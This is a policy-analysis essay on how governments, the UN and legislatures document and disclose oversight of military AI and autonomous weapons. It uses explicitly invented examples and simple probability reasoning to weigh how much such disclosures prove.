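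In January 2020 Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, created an 18-member defence ethics committee drawn from inside and outside the forces. It has no power to approve or stop a project. In April 2021 it published an opinion that advised France against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders kept control of them.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) puts most weight on individual responsibility. At every stage of a system's life, one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is responsible for it. Before handing the system to a successor, for example when it moves from purchase into service, the officer must document and accept its risks, limits and controls and explain them to the successor. The policy covers the armed forces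 and two intelligence agencies but not the Australian Signals Directorate, which gathers electronic intelligence and follows its own AI principles.

India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces in October 2024. It sets out five principles (reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy) and gives developers and evaluators criteria for each. China has published position papers on military AI, including one submitted to the United Nations in 2021, but no comparable framework for its own forces is publicly known.

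| | Binding or advisory | Responsible officials | Required documents | Outside members | Published outputs | Latest dated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Principles are official policy; toolkit is voluntary | Chief of Responsible AI, named in 2025 | None under the toolkit | Outside advisers drafted the principles | Principles, pathway, toolkit, strategy | January 2026 |
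| United Kingdom | Binding on staff, with room for delay | One senior officer per organisation | Risk assessment, yearly assurance statement | Yes, on an advisory panel | Directive, panel minutes, progress report | October 2025 |
| NATO | Political commitment | One nominee per member state | None yet known; standard planned | Governments choose nominees from various sectors | Principles, strategy summaries | July 2024 |
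| France | Advisory | Committee members, by name | None known | Yes | Committee opinions | At least April 2021 |
| Australia | Binding, except on one intelligence agency | One Accountable Officer per system | Records of handovers, delegations and accepted risks | No ethics board in the policy | The policy | 2025 |
| India | Guidelines; force unclear | None known | Evaluation criteria; duty to file results unclear | Not known | Principles | October 2024 |

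### Turning a principle into a file

Under the Pentagon's 2020 wording, AI is traceable if "relevant personnel" understand it well enough and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit. Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly* calls this internal transparency, because it informs the military's own operators and commanders rather than outsiders. The principle can still help outsiders indirectly if applying it leaves records that an auditor with access can examine, and the toolkit is supposed to produce those records.

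Heron is a hypothetical program that scans drone footage and flags vehicles that may be carrying rocket launchers. An analyst decides what to do about each one. Because Heron only makes recommendations, the weapon rules probably do not apply to it, and its developers would rely on the general framework.

The Heron team opens the toolkit on a website. CDAO built the toolkit around six activities, including "Log for Traceability". Team members pick their roles so that engineers and lawyers see different questions, and a chart shows who must answer each one. They record risks as short factual statements of concern, which for Heron might include that the model's training data contains few vehicles covered in snow.

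CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* requires the team to say at the design stage how it will create and maintain its data cards and model cards, which are short standard summaries of a data set or a model. The team also has to say whether people will be able to see how Heron reached a decision, work it out afterwards or do neither, and explain why the team chose that design. CDAO's *Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* provides the blank cards and a table showing who fills in each part of the data card.

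During development, the questions in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* become more specific, covering where the data came from, who collected it and why, who labelled it, and how it was altered. For Heron, the answer might be 40,000 images from army exercises, labelled by a contractor. Another question concerns a traceability matrix, a table that links each version of the model to its test results. One row could record that version 2.3 missed 6% of launchers and wrongly flagged 2% of buses. The team also has to consider whether its contract lets auditors inspect the model, and whether it and the supplier have budgeted for keeping these records up to date.

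Before fielding, CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment* adds questions about logging failures, finding their causes, protecting whistleblowers and auditing the sensors, data, model and users. The team can then export its answers as a PDF or in a machine-readable format.

Suppose Heron later flags a school bus as a launcher and the analyst accepts the recommendation. An auditor could ask for the file and find out which version was running, whether its training images included buses, and whether tests had already exposed the problem. She could then ask the people responsible for answering those questions why they went ahead. Without the file, she would have to rely on what they remembered.

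However, the toolkit is voluntary and the team assesses itself. A team can truthfully answer yes to one question if it has "plans" to use a traceability matrix, even if it never builds one. The questions also don't prevent a team from writing all its answers the week before an audit. CDAO now offers an "AI Assurance Toolkit", apparently the same tool under a new name, on networks approved for public and for sensitive unclassified information. A team working on a secret system would presumably have to keep its answers somewhere else.

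A rival would learn almost nothing from the blank questions, but a completed file would show which vehicles Heron misses and in what conditions. Britain is more guarded even about the questions. Part 2 of *JSP 936*, which contains the British toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not currently available to the general public, according to a website that the government's defence laboratory helped to create. Outsiders know that British teams must assess ethical risk, but not exactly which questions they have to answer. A separate handbook, the AIPH, gives suppliers some idea of the evidence the ministry expects, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

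### Which features are hard to fake

Principles, published rules, blank forms and most guidance are weak evidence that anyone follows or uses them. Disclosures are harder to fake if they cost money or give someone the means to embarrass the ministry.

A state can provide a little evidence of control by naming its responsible-AI officers. FedScoop reported in 2022 that Diane Staheli was the Pentagon's responsible-AI chief, and slides by Johnson (2025) name Matthew Johnson as holding the post. A named official can testify, resign or talk to reporters, and outsiders may notice if nobody fills the post. But appointing someone is easy, and the appointee may have little power. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with a Responsible AI Senior Officer, including the army, the navy and the company that builds Britain's nuclear warheads. It does not name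 the officers, and it explains that their job is to make sure that procedures exist, not to develop, test or certify AI systems. The list is good evidence that the ministry has set up a structure, but it gives little evidence about any particular system.

Budgets would be stronger evidence, because money spent on audits cannot be spent on drones and legislators can check where it went. The American toolkit prompts teams to set money aside, but it does not give an amount, and neither does the British report or the Australian policy.

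The British report admits that the work is at a "formative stage" and names the shortage of qualified staff as the biggest challenge in every organisation's statement. Over half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, so as many as eight of the 17 had not. A ministry that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left these problems out, although complaining about a lack of staff is also a way to ask for more money. The report does not give the number of AI systems or rejected projects. It promises to act on its "recommendations" but does not list them, so there may be a longer internal version. Readers have to take on trust its finding that oversight keeps pace with the use of AI.

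Published opinions from a board with outside members are harder to fake than anything else in the table, because the members can publicly object if the ministry misrepresents their views. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) list academics from Portsmouth, King's College London and Oxford, as well as Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons.

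The panel is less independent than its membership suggests. Paul Lincoln, then the second permanent secretary, chaired the September meeting. The holder of that post also receives the yearly assurance statements and approves the riskiest projects, so outside members give their advice in a meeting run by the official whose decisions they might most need to challenge. The panel met ten times between its creation in 2021 and October 2025. It reviewed draft policies and some real cases, but it cannot block a project.

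A board's published opinions matter as much as its membership. The French committee's opinion on autonomous weapons agreed with Parly, who had already said in 2019 that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine. An opinion rejecting something the minister wanted would have been much stronger evidence that the ministry takes its principles seriously. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry that takes its principles seriously would publish such an opinion with probability 0.4, and one that ignores them with probability 0.1. Publication would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, and would raise an outsider's confidence that the ministry is serious from 50% to 80%.

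### How the United States redefined responsible AI

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 and gave a speech on it three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the speech, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said "gone are the days of equitable AI" and that responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely" and within the laws that govern the department.

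The definition explicitly drops one of the 2020 principles and has no clear counterpart for two others, traceability and governability. On paper, a system with poor records and no reliable off switch could meet the definition if it was truthful, secure and lawful. Some systems would still face further requirements under other rules, such as those for autonomous weapons.

Many AI companies have usage policies that forbid certain uses of their models. In the Department of War (2026) strategy, Hegseth also ordered the department to use models free of any such limits on lawful military applications, and to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days, by early July 2026. The companies' policies had been a modest outside check on the military, though one set by unelected companies. Without them, the remaining limits are the law, which the department's own lawyers interpret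 first, and whatever internal rules survive.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. There is a reasonable case for some of this, because troops may die while better software awaits approval, and frequent trials with real users can expose faults that a paper review would miss. The strategy also calls for benchmarks of model objectivity. If the Pentagon published the benchmarks and results, outsiders would have a more measurable standard than the word "equitable".

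Hegseth's strategy neither cancels nor mentions the 2020 principles. He told CDAO, the office that maintains the toolkit, to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. The page for the renamed toolkit still includes a promise of alignment with the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", and the new department name shows that someone has edited the page since September 2025 and kept the principles. In July 2026 CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still pointed readers to them. The 2020 announcement now carries a warning that it is part of a historical collection and may be out of date, but the website may simply put that label on old news. Outsiders can't tell whether the five principles still guide decisions.

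A government can keep the phrase "responsible AI" and change its meaning. The United States had a responsible-AI policy both before and after January 2026, so someone who checked only whether one existed would have missed the change. The 2020 principles had no more legal protection than the new definition, because a defence secretary issued each on his own authority. A later secretary could reverse the change just as easily.

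Britain's principles have been steadier so far. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the ministry had by then issued JSP 936 to its own staff. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government that July, and in November the ministry published JSP 936 with the 2022 principles repeated word for word. The change of government was only a mild test of the principles, because the two parties did not disagree much about the subject.

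Legislation would offer more protection. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutory requirements, so if Congress had written traceability into law, Hegseth would have needed Congress's consent to remove it.

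## What states have told the United Nations about their own controls

Most of the rules described so far come from a few governments that chose to publish them. In 2024 the United Nations (UN) gave every government a chance to describe its controls. The General Assembly had adopted resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023. Austria proposed it with 43 co-sponsors, and 152 states voted for it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Next steps for treaty on killer robots* (2024). In the resolution, the Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views on the challenges these weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force. It did not ask governments how they control their own weapons, so any information they gave on that was voluntary.

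### How the 2024 report came about

On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office sent a formal diplomatic letter to all member and observer states. Guterres published the replies received by 25 May in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024, UN document A/79/88). The first 19 pages summarize the replies and give his conclusions. The summary attributes most opinions to "several States" without naming them, but the annex contains each of these replies, in full or shortened, under the name of the government that sent it.

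*Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) puts the number of states that contributed to the report at 73. The annex has only 43 replies from single governments, including the State of Palestine, an observer. Two joint texts bring the number of states to 60, and a conference summary that Austria attached, which names the states that endorsed it, brings it to 70. Late replies may explain the rest. The joint texts and the summary argue for a treaty and don't describe any state's own controls, so only the individual replies, which came from fewer than a quarter of the UN's 193 members, can serve as evidence about national controls.

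### What eleven replies disclose

The table covers eleven replies, from states ranging from Pakistan, which wants a new treaty, to Israel, which considers existing law sufficient. It omits the replies of the United States, Britain and Russia. "Own" means the government described something it does or has itself. "For all" means it recommended the measure to states in general or cited a general duty, without describing its own practice.

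| State | Domestic rule | Review body | Testing duty | Legal review | System held back | In its own words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | For all | None | None | Own | None | "Canada conducts national legal reviews of new weapons" |
| China | None | None | None | None | None | "States should innovate responsibly" |
| France | For all | None | None | For all | None | "Human control may take various forms" |
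| Germany | NATO principles | None | For all | For all | None | "The decision over life and death must be made by humans" |
| India | None | None | None | For all | None | "Transparency and confidence-building measures are critical" |
| Israel | None | None | None | None | None | "Human control is not an end in and of itself" |
| Japan | None | None | None | For all | Rules out one category | "does not intend to develop" weapons with no human involvement |
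| Moldova | Own | None | None | For all | None | "Minister of Defence Decision No. 275/2006" |
| Netherlands | Own, partly in draft | None | For all | For all | None | "drafting additional internal policies on this theme" |
| Pakistan | For all | For all | For all | For all | None | "an effective oversight, investigative and redressal mechanism" |
| South Korea | None | None | None | None | None | Human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" |

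None of the eleven states named a national body that reviews such weapons, described its own testing or gave an example of a system it had rejected or delayed. Only Canada said it carries out legal reviews. Japan came closest to reporting restraint by promising not to develop a whole category of weapon, but that promise does not show that its officials have ever stopped a system.

Moldova gave the most exact references, down to the number of the ministerial decision that approved its army's instruction on the law of armed conflict. The 2006 instruction covers the conduct of troops in general, so it has little bearing on control of AI. The Netherlands gave a more useful reply, citing a 2022 letter to parliament that sets out the government's policy and admitting that the defence ministry is still writing internal rules.

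Governments often told the UN less than they had already published at home. France, for instance, did not mention its defence ethics committee or the committee's 2021 opinion against fully autonomous lethal weapons. A blank in the table is therefore weak evidence that a state lacks that control.

The replies also use different definitions. The Dutch definition is much the same as the Pentagon's. Germany reserves the term for weapons that act outside human control and can change their own objectives. It excludes the Patriot air-defence system, even in automatic mode, because Patriot's software follows fixed rules and does not calculate probabilities. Russia would define these weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed systems "other than ammunition".

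The definitions give different results for the Wren, the invented drone that hunts for a given model of tank. It is an autonomous weapon under the Dutch definition but not under the German one, because a soldier sets its task and can call off the attack. Russia could exclude it by classing it as a munition. All three governments could truthfully claim to control every lethal autonomous weapon they own, but only the Dutch claim would cover the Wren.

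Some statements are unclear. Honduras, for example, wrote that it "has basic autonomous weapons systems". It may have meant something ordinary, such as a drone with an autopilot, or the phrase may be a poor translation from Spanish. The UN could have cleared this up with one question, but the process has no step for asking it.

Russia sees no duty to say more, pointing out that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I neither prescribes a method for legal reviews nor obliges states to give anyone information about them. It called a universal mandatory mechanism for such reviews futile. New Zealand read the law the same way but argued that, because there are no common standards and no duty to share results, states need specific rules on autonomous weapons as well as reviews.

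### The second round in 2025

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The resolution asked for states' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Secretary-General Guterres published the answers in June 2025 as document A/80/78, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe it as the first report by a secretary-general on the subject.

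The United Nations library lists 31 states that contributed. Of these, 24 had also replied individually in 2024, including China, Russia, India, Israel, France and Britain, so their statements can be compared over time. Ukraine and Iran contributed too, although neither had sent its own reply in 2024. The United States, which publishes the most about its controls, is not on the list. Neither is Canada, the only government in the table that had described its own legal reviews.

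It is unclear whether any of them disclosed more about its own oversight the second time. Any change between the two years might also reflect differences in the questions. For example, a government might describe how it checks software that sorts intelligence only because the 2025 request covered such software. In a separate 2025 report, the United Nations noted that a growing number of states had adopted national strategy documents on military AI. Readers may learn more from those documents than from the replies.

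### The review conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and their Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

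News accounts of the outcome mention no decision on transparency or on sharing legal-review practice. The conference also failed to review how states implement the existing convention, a more routine form of accountability. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was disappointed that disputes over procedure had prevented this review. Diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, said that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure.

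The new mandate still leaves room for a reporting duty. In 2024 several states had proposed that an instrument require regular reports on how each state implements it. France suggested voluntary exchanges about national measures, and Italy wanted a body through which members could share information on legal reviews. South Korea favoured sharing national policies. India also accepted voluntary exchanges, subject to national security and to commercial limits on proprietary information. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block a duty to report.

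### What the replies are worth

A state gives up almost no secrecy by replying to the UN, since each government decides what to write. The copy of its 2024 reply that Israel submitted is marked "unclassified" in Hebrew. The replies are also public, official and dated. If Japan began to develop a lethal weapon that works with no human involvement, a member of its parliament or a foreign diplomat could quote its 2024 promise not to. States with no published directive on autonomous weapons can use a reply to put their position on record, and outsiders can check whether the wording changes in the next one.

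Nobody checks the replies that states send to the UN, and each government chooses what to cover. Stop Killer Robots tried to make the replies comparable in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024), which has a summary for each state. The entry for Argentina, for example, opens with its support for a binding treaty. The summaries help campaigners and diplomats but contain little about how states oversee their own weapons.

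Because states were not asked directly about their controls, a state's silence about a control is only weak evidence that it lacks one. As an example with invented figures, suppose a state that conducts legal reviews would mention them in an open-ended reply with probability 0.2, and a state that neglects them would falsely claim them with probability 0.1. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that a state conducts reviews would become 67% confident if the state claimed to. Silence would lower that confidence only to 47%, because most states of either kind would say nothing.

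Now suppose a form asks every state directly whether it conducts these reviews. A state that does would answer yes with probability 0.9, and one that does not would falsely answer yes with probability 0.5. A yes raises confidence to 64%, about as much as before, and a no or a blank lowers it to 17%. The form would improve the evidence mainly by making it harder for a state to avoid the subject unnoticed.

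### A standard form

A useful form could fit on one page. The six fields below would cover procedures, and only the last would cover how often officials use them.

| Field | What the state fills in | Secrecy cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Whether its answers cover every weapon that selects and engages targets after activation, and which types or agencies it leaves out | None, if it lists broad types and not programmes |
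| Rule | Title, date, issuing office and latest change | None |
| Decision-makers | Which offices approve these weapons, whether they can refuse, and who can grant a waiver | None |
| Testing | Whether troops must test a weapon under realistic conditions before fielding, and which software changes require new tests | None for the duty, high for the results |
| Legal review | Whether a review is compulsory, at what stages, and after which changes | None |
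| Practice | How many reviews, refusals, restrictions and waivers there were in the past five years | Some |

The scope field would deal with the problem of the Wren. It would replace each state's own definition with a common description, so a government that wanted to exclude munitions or air defence would have to say so. Outsiders could then test a specific claim against what they see on a battlefield or at an arms fair, though the disclosure would not prove that the state had declared every system.

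The fields on rules, decision-makers, testing and legal review mostly show that a rule exists, so a state can fill them in without revealing its capabilities. Only the practice field bears on whether officials apply the rules, and filling it in does reveal something. The Pentagon's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed senior review would have belonged in this field. A government worried about revealing its plans could report numbers in bands, such as none, one to five, or more than five. Five-year totals would also hide the timing of any one programme. Even so, a small state with a single project could reveal that project's fate by reporting one refusal. No field would show whether the controls work, because that requires test results.

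Whether such a form exists would probably depend on the choice of forum. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, as it did with resolution 78/241, so it could ask the secretary-general to attach the form to his next request for views. States could ignore it, and those that object to any outside interest in their reviews, as Russia does, probably would, although Russia replied in both 2024 and 2025. If a state filled in the form one year and left a field empty the next, other governments would at least have a reason to ask why.

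## Reports that parliaments require from the military

A parliament can pass a law that obliges the defence ministry to report on its controls, whereas the United Nations can only ask a government about them. Such a law usually sets a deadline, lists what the report must contain and names the committees that will receive it. Officials put anything sensitive in a classified annex for committee members and cleared staff. Outsiders can read the law and sometimes an unclassified part of the report. They can also see how the committee responds, for example by questioning officials in public, cutting a programme's budget or rewriting the law.

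The US Congress has required reports on autonomous weapons in three consecutive annual defence acts. Each act is named after a budget year but usually passes late in the previous calendar year. For example, the 2026 act became law in December 2025. Reports on weapons go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Provision | Deadline | What Congress must receive | Status in early December 2026 |
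| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 251, 2024 act | 30 days after any change to Directive 3000.09 | A description of the change and the reasons for it | No notice publicly known since the rewrite ordered in June |
| Section 1066, 2025 act | 31 December 2025, then yearly to the end of 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons by outcome of senior review | Delivery of the first report unconfirmed, no public copy known |
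| Section 1061, 2026 act | 30 days after each waiver | The rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | No notice publicly known |
| Section 1535, 2026 act | 31 January 2027 | A policy and strategy for advanced AI | Not yet due |

### What the duties cover

Section 251 requires the defense secretary to notify Congress when the directive itself changes. If Pete Hegseth met the September deadline for rewriting it, the committees should have received an explanation by early October. If he has not finished the rewrite, no explanation is due yet.

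Section 1066 of the US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025 requires the defence secretary to list every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved and every one that received a waiver, with the dates. The list must also include weapons still under review and those that officials did not approve. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. DefenseScoop (2024) noted that when Congress drafted the section, Pentagon officials were still avoiding public questions about which weapons had gone through senior review.

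Truthful lists, above all the list of refusals, would be strong evidence that officials apply the rule. They would be weaker evidence that officials apply it to every weapon they should. If the Army decided that the Wren, the invented tank-hunting drone, was exempt from senior review, the Wren would appear on none of the lists. Section 1066 does not define "lethal", so officials could also argue about whether to list a drone that rams other drones. The first report had to cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", which left Hegseth to decide how far back to look.

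Congress widened the lists in the 2026 act. The secretary must now also report any weapon that failed a legal review under the directive or had the review waived.

The same act created the duty to report each waiver as it happens (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*). If the deputy secretary of defense waived senior review for the Wren on 1 March, the committees would have to receive written notice by 31 March. By then the Wren could already be in combat, and the section gives the committees no power to stop it.

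If the Pentagon kept the waiver in place for three years, the section would not clearly require a second notice. The yearly report might list the waiver only once, because each later report covers only the period since the last one. To close this gap, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suggest in *The NDAA* that Congress require an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

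Section 1535 orders the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, with a report due on 31 January 2027. The committee is led by the deputy secretary, who also grants waivers, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who also sits on the senior review. Its report must assess what rivals are doing and propose how to evaluate, adopt and govern advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most tasks. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. It was supposed to exist by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by 30 June.

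Even a thorough report from this committee would describe plans, so it would mostly show that a rule exists. Section 1533 of the same act may eventually produce better evidence. It requires the Pentagon to have a common method for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess all major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. If 300 analysts used Heron, the invented program that flags possible rocket launchers in drone footage, the Pentagon might never have to assess it under this section.

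### Whether the reports arrived

The first report under section 1066 was due on 31 December 2025. No public copy had been found by early December 2026, and there is no public confirmation that the committees received one. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer describes the reporting requirement but does not mention a completed report. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

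The law requires an unclassified report but does not require anyone to publish it. An earlier reporting duty shows that such a report can remain undisclosed. In 2017 fighters in Niger killed four American soldiers, and many members of Congress seemed not to have known that US troops were operating there. Congress then required a report every six months on the countries and organisations against which the United States was using force under a 2001 law. Just Security's *Analyzing Previously Undisclosed Use of Force Reports* made public a previously undisclosed, unclassified report. The article also said that the Biden administration had failed to comply, fully or at all, with several such reporting duties.

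The lack of a public copy is therefore poor evidence about whether the Pentagon delivered its report on autonomous weapons. The report could have reached the committees on time and stayed in their files, or it could be a year late. A committee could settle the question by announcing the date it received the report, which would reveal almost nothing secret.

Congress can press a ministry that ignores a deadline. The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence act would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) mentions that Congress could also withhold money for autonomous weapons.

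### Reports drafted with AI

Some of the reports that parliaments receive may be partly written by a language model. On 12 June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described using AI to write a yearly report to Congress. He was speaking at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and said the relevant papers were loaded into the tool, according to the news article *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Michael is also the under secretary for research and engineering, so he is one of the officials who must approve autonomous weapons before formal development. It is not known whether the Pentagon has used AI for its reports on those weapons.

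The Pentagon must send Congress hundreds of reports a year, and a language model could help staff finish them sooner. It hardly matters whether a person or a model drafts a list of weapons and dates, provided an official checks it against the records. Using a model to draft the rationale for a waiver is riskier, because the committees want to know why the deputy secretary thought the need was urgent, and a model can write a plausible reason from the files whether or not it was the real one. Drafting by hand also makes staff notice when a record is missing.

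Committees could guard against this by asking for the signed decision memo along with the report. They can also rely on government auditors, who recently examined ten of the Pentagon's AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

### The unfinished 2027 defence act

In early December 2026 the 2027 defence act was not yet law, so it had added no duties. The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July, largely along party lines. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that an attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that by late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were negotiating a common text.

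The Senate committee's draft goes furthest on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it would write the review process into law and require that people can supervise a weapon and stop it. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and could not use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The draft does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether that exception would survive.

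The committee's Republican majority accepted this text even though it largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The text also borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons. It would also require a report to Congress every six months for about five years. Neither bill has become law.

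The House committee's draft covers more of the AI used in targeting than the existing directive does. It would make the Pentagon issue or revise rules for software that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such rules would cover Heron. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change", and that the Pentagon had used a lot of this software to plan strikes in the war with Iran. The draft gives the Pentagon a year to write the rules and more freedom over their content than the Senate draft does.

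The bill the House passed also includes a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. An incident log would be some of the best evidence on whether controls work, because it would record their failures. A rival would want it for the same reason, so the public would probably see totals at most.

Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, and he wants Congress to give it special powers. According to a memo of 30 November quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without legislation. If delegation gave the Pentagon what it wants, legislators who had hoped to attach reporting conditions to the new command would lose some of their bargaining power.

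### Questions asked in public

Legislators can also question the military publicly. On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. In the letter (Gallego 2026), he warned that a hurried update could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. He also feared that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an accident so that the host country would expel American forces.

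Hegseth could have answered some of the questions without revealing anything useful to a rival. For example, Gallego asked whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory and how often, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones, has its own staff for preventing civilian harm. Other answers would have been more sensitive, such as the Pentagon's assessment of whether adversaries want to exploit accidents. Hegseth could have answered the harmless questions in public and the rest in a classified annex.

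Gallego had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, before his deadline. It is unclear whether he received one later. Unlike section 1066, a letter from one senator does not create a legal duty to answer.

An unnamed defence official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the official's statement did not address what Gallego had asked.

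More came out at a public hearing in May 2026, when Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, told a Senate subcommittee that Pentagon policy was probably lagging behind the growth of autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Michael agreed the directive "absolutely needs updating" and said he expected such policies to change more often than in the past. This gave outsiders just over two weeks' warning before Trump ordered the rewrite.

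### What a committee's silence is worth

Members who have read a classified annex are not allowed to reveal its contents, so outsiders have to judge whether officials apply the review rule by whether those members complain. How much outsiders can infer from silence depends on who leads the committee. The figures in the table are invented, and they assume an outsider who starts out 50% confident that officials apply the rule.

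| Committee leadership | Chance of a public complaint if officials apply the rule | Chance of a public complaint if they don't | Confidence after silence | Confidence after a complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governing party | 2% | 10% | 52% | 17% |
| Opposition | 30% | 60% | 64% | 33% |

When the governing party leads a committee, the committee's silence is almost no evidence that all is well, because its leaders would rarely embarrass their own ministers. A complaint from them is unusual and so is stronger evidence of a problem, which is why Ernst's remark carried more weight than the same words from a Democrat would have. An opposition chair may complain for political advantage even when little is wrong, so a complaint from one is weaker evidence of a problem, while silence is stronger evidence that there isn't one.

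In January 2027 Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. They have pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Members of both parties on the defence committees can already read the reports, but the chair decides which hearings to hold, so Democratic chairs will be able to call officials to explain the steering committee's report and the second yearly report on autonomous weapons. They may find it harder to question companies without the White House knowing. In November, Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Banner Brief* reported on an executive order that tells federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work.

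A rival also has reason to discount a committee's silence, since the committee's members share the government's interest in hiding a weakness. It will learn more from what they do. If a committee cut the Wren's budget soon after receiving a classified report, and the cut appeared in public budget tables, the rival could guess that the drone had problems even if none of the annex had been disclosed. Such guesses can be wrong. A rival might infer that Congress imposed the new duty to report waivers because the first yearly report had revealed many of them, but Congress imposed it before that report was due.

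### Britain and Germany

No known British law requires the Ministry of Defence to send parliament lists like those in section 1066. Instead, in 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up a temporary committee on AI in weapon systems, which heard experts and ministers in public. In *Proceed with Caution*, published that December, the committee warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability and asked the government to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. In its written reply in early 2024, the government declined to adopt a definition.

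Outsiders can read both the questions asked in the British inquiry and the answers, including a refusal. The American reports have given them less so far. The British committee had no legal right to a list of approved or rejected weapons, and it ceased to exist after it reported. It could tell outsiders what the government's policy was, but much less about whether officials followed it.

Germany's constitution gives the defence committee of its parliament, the Bundestag, the powers of a committee of inquiry. The committee must investigate a matter if a quarter of its members request it, so the governing parties cannot use their majority to block an investigation. The committee usually meets in private, and the public may learn little of what it finds. Still, if the opposition could have forced an investigation and chose not to, outsiders have some reason for confidence.

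## Findings published by audit offices and inspectors general

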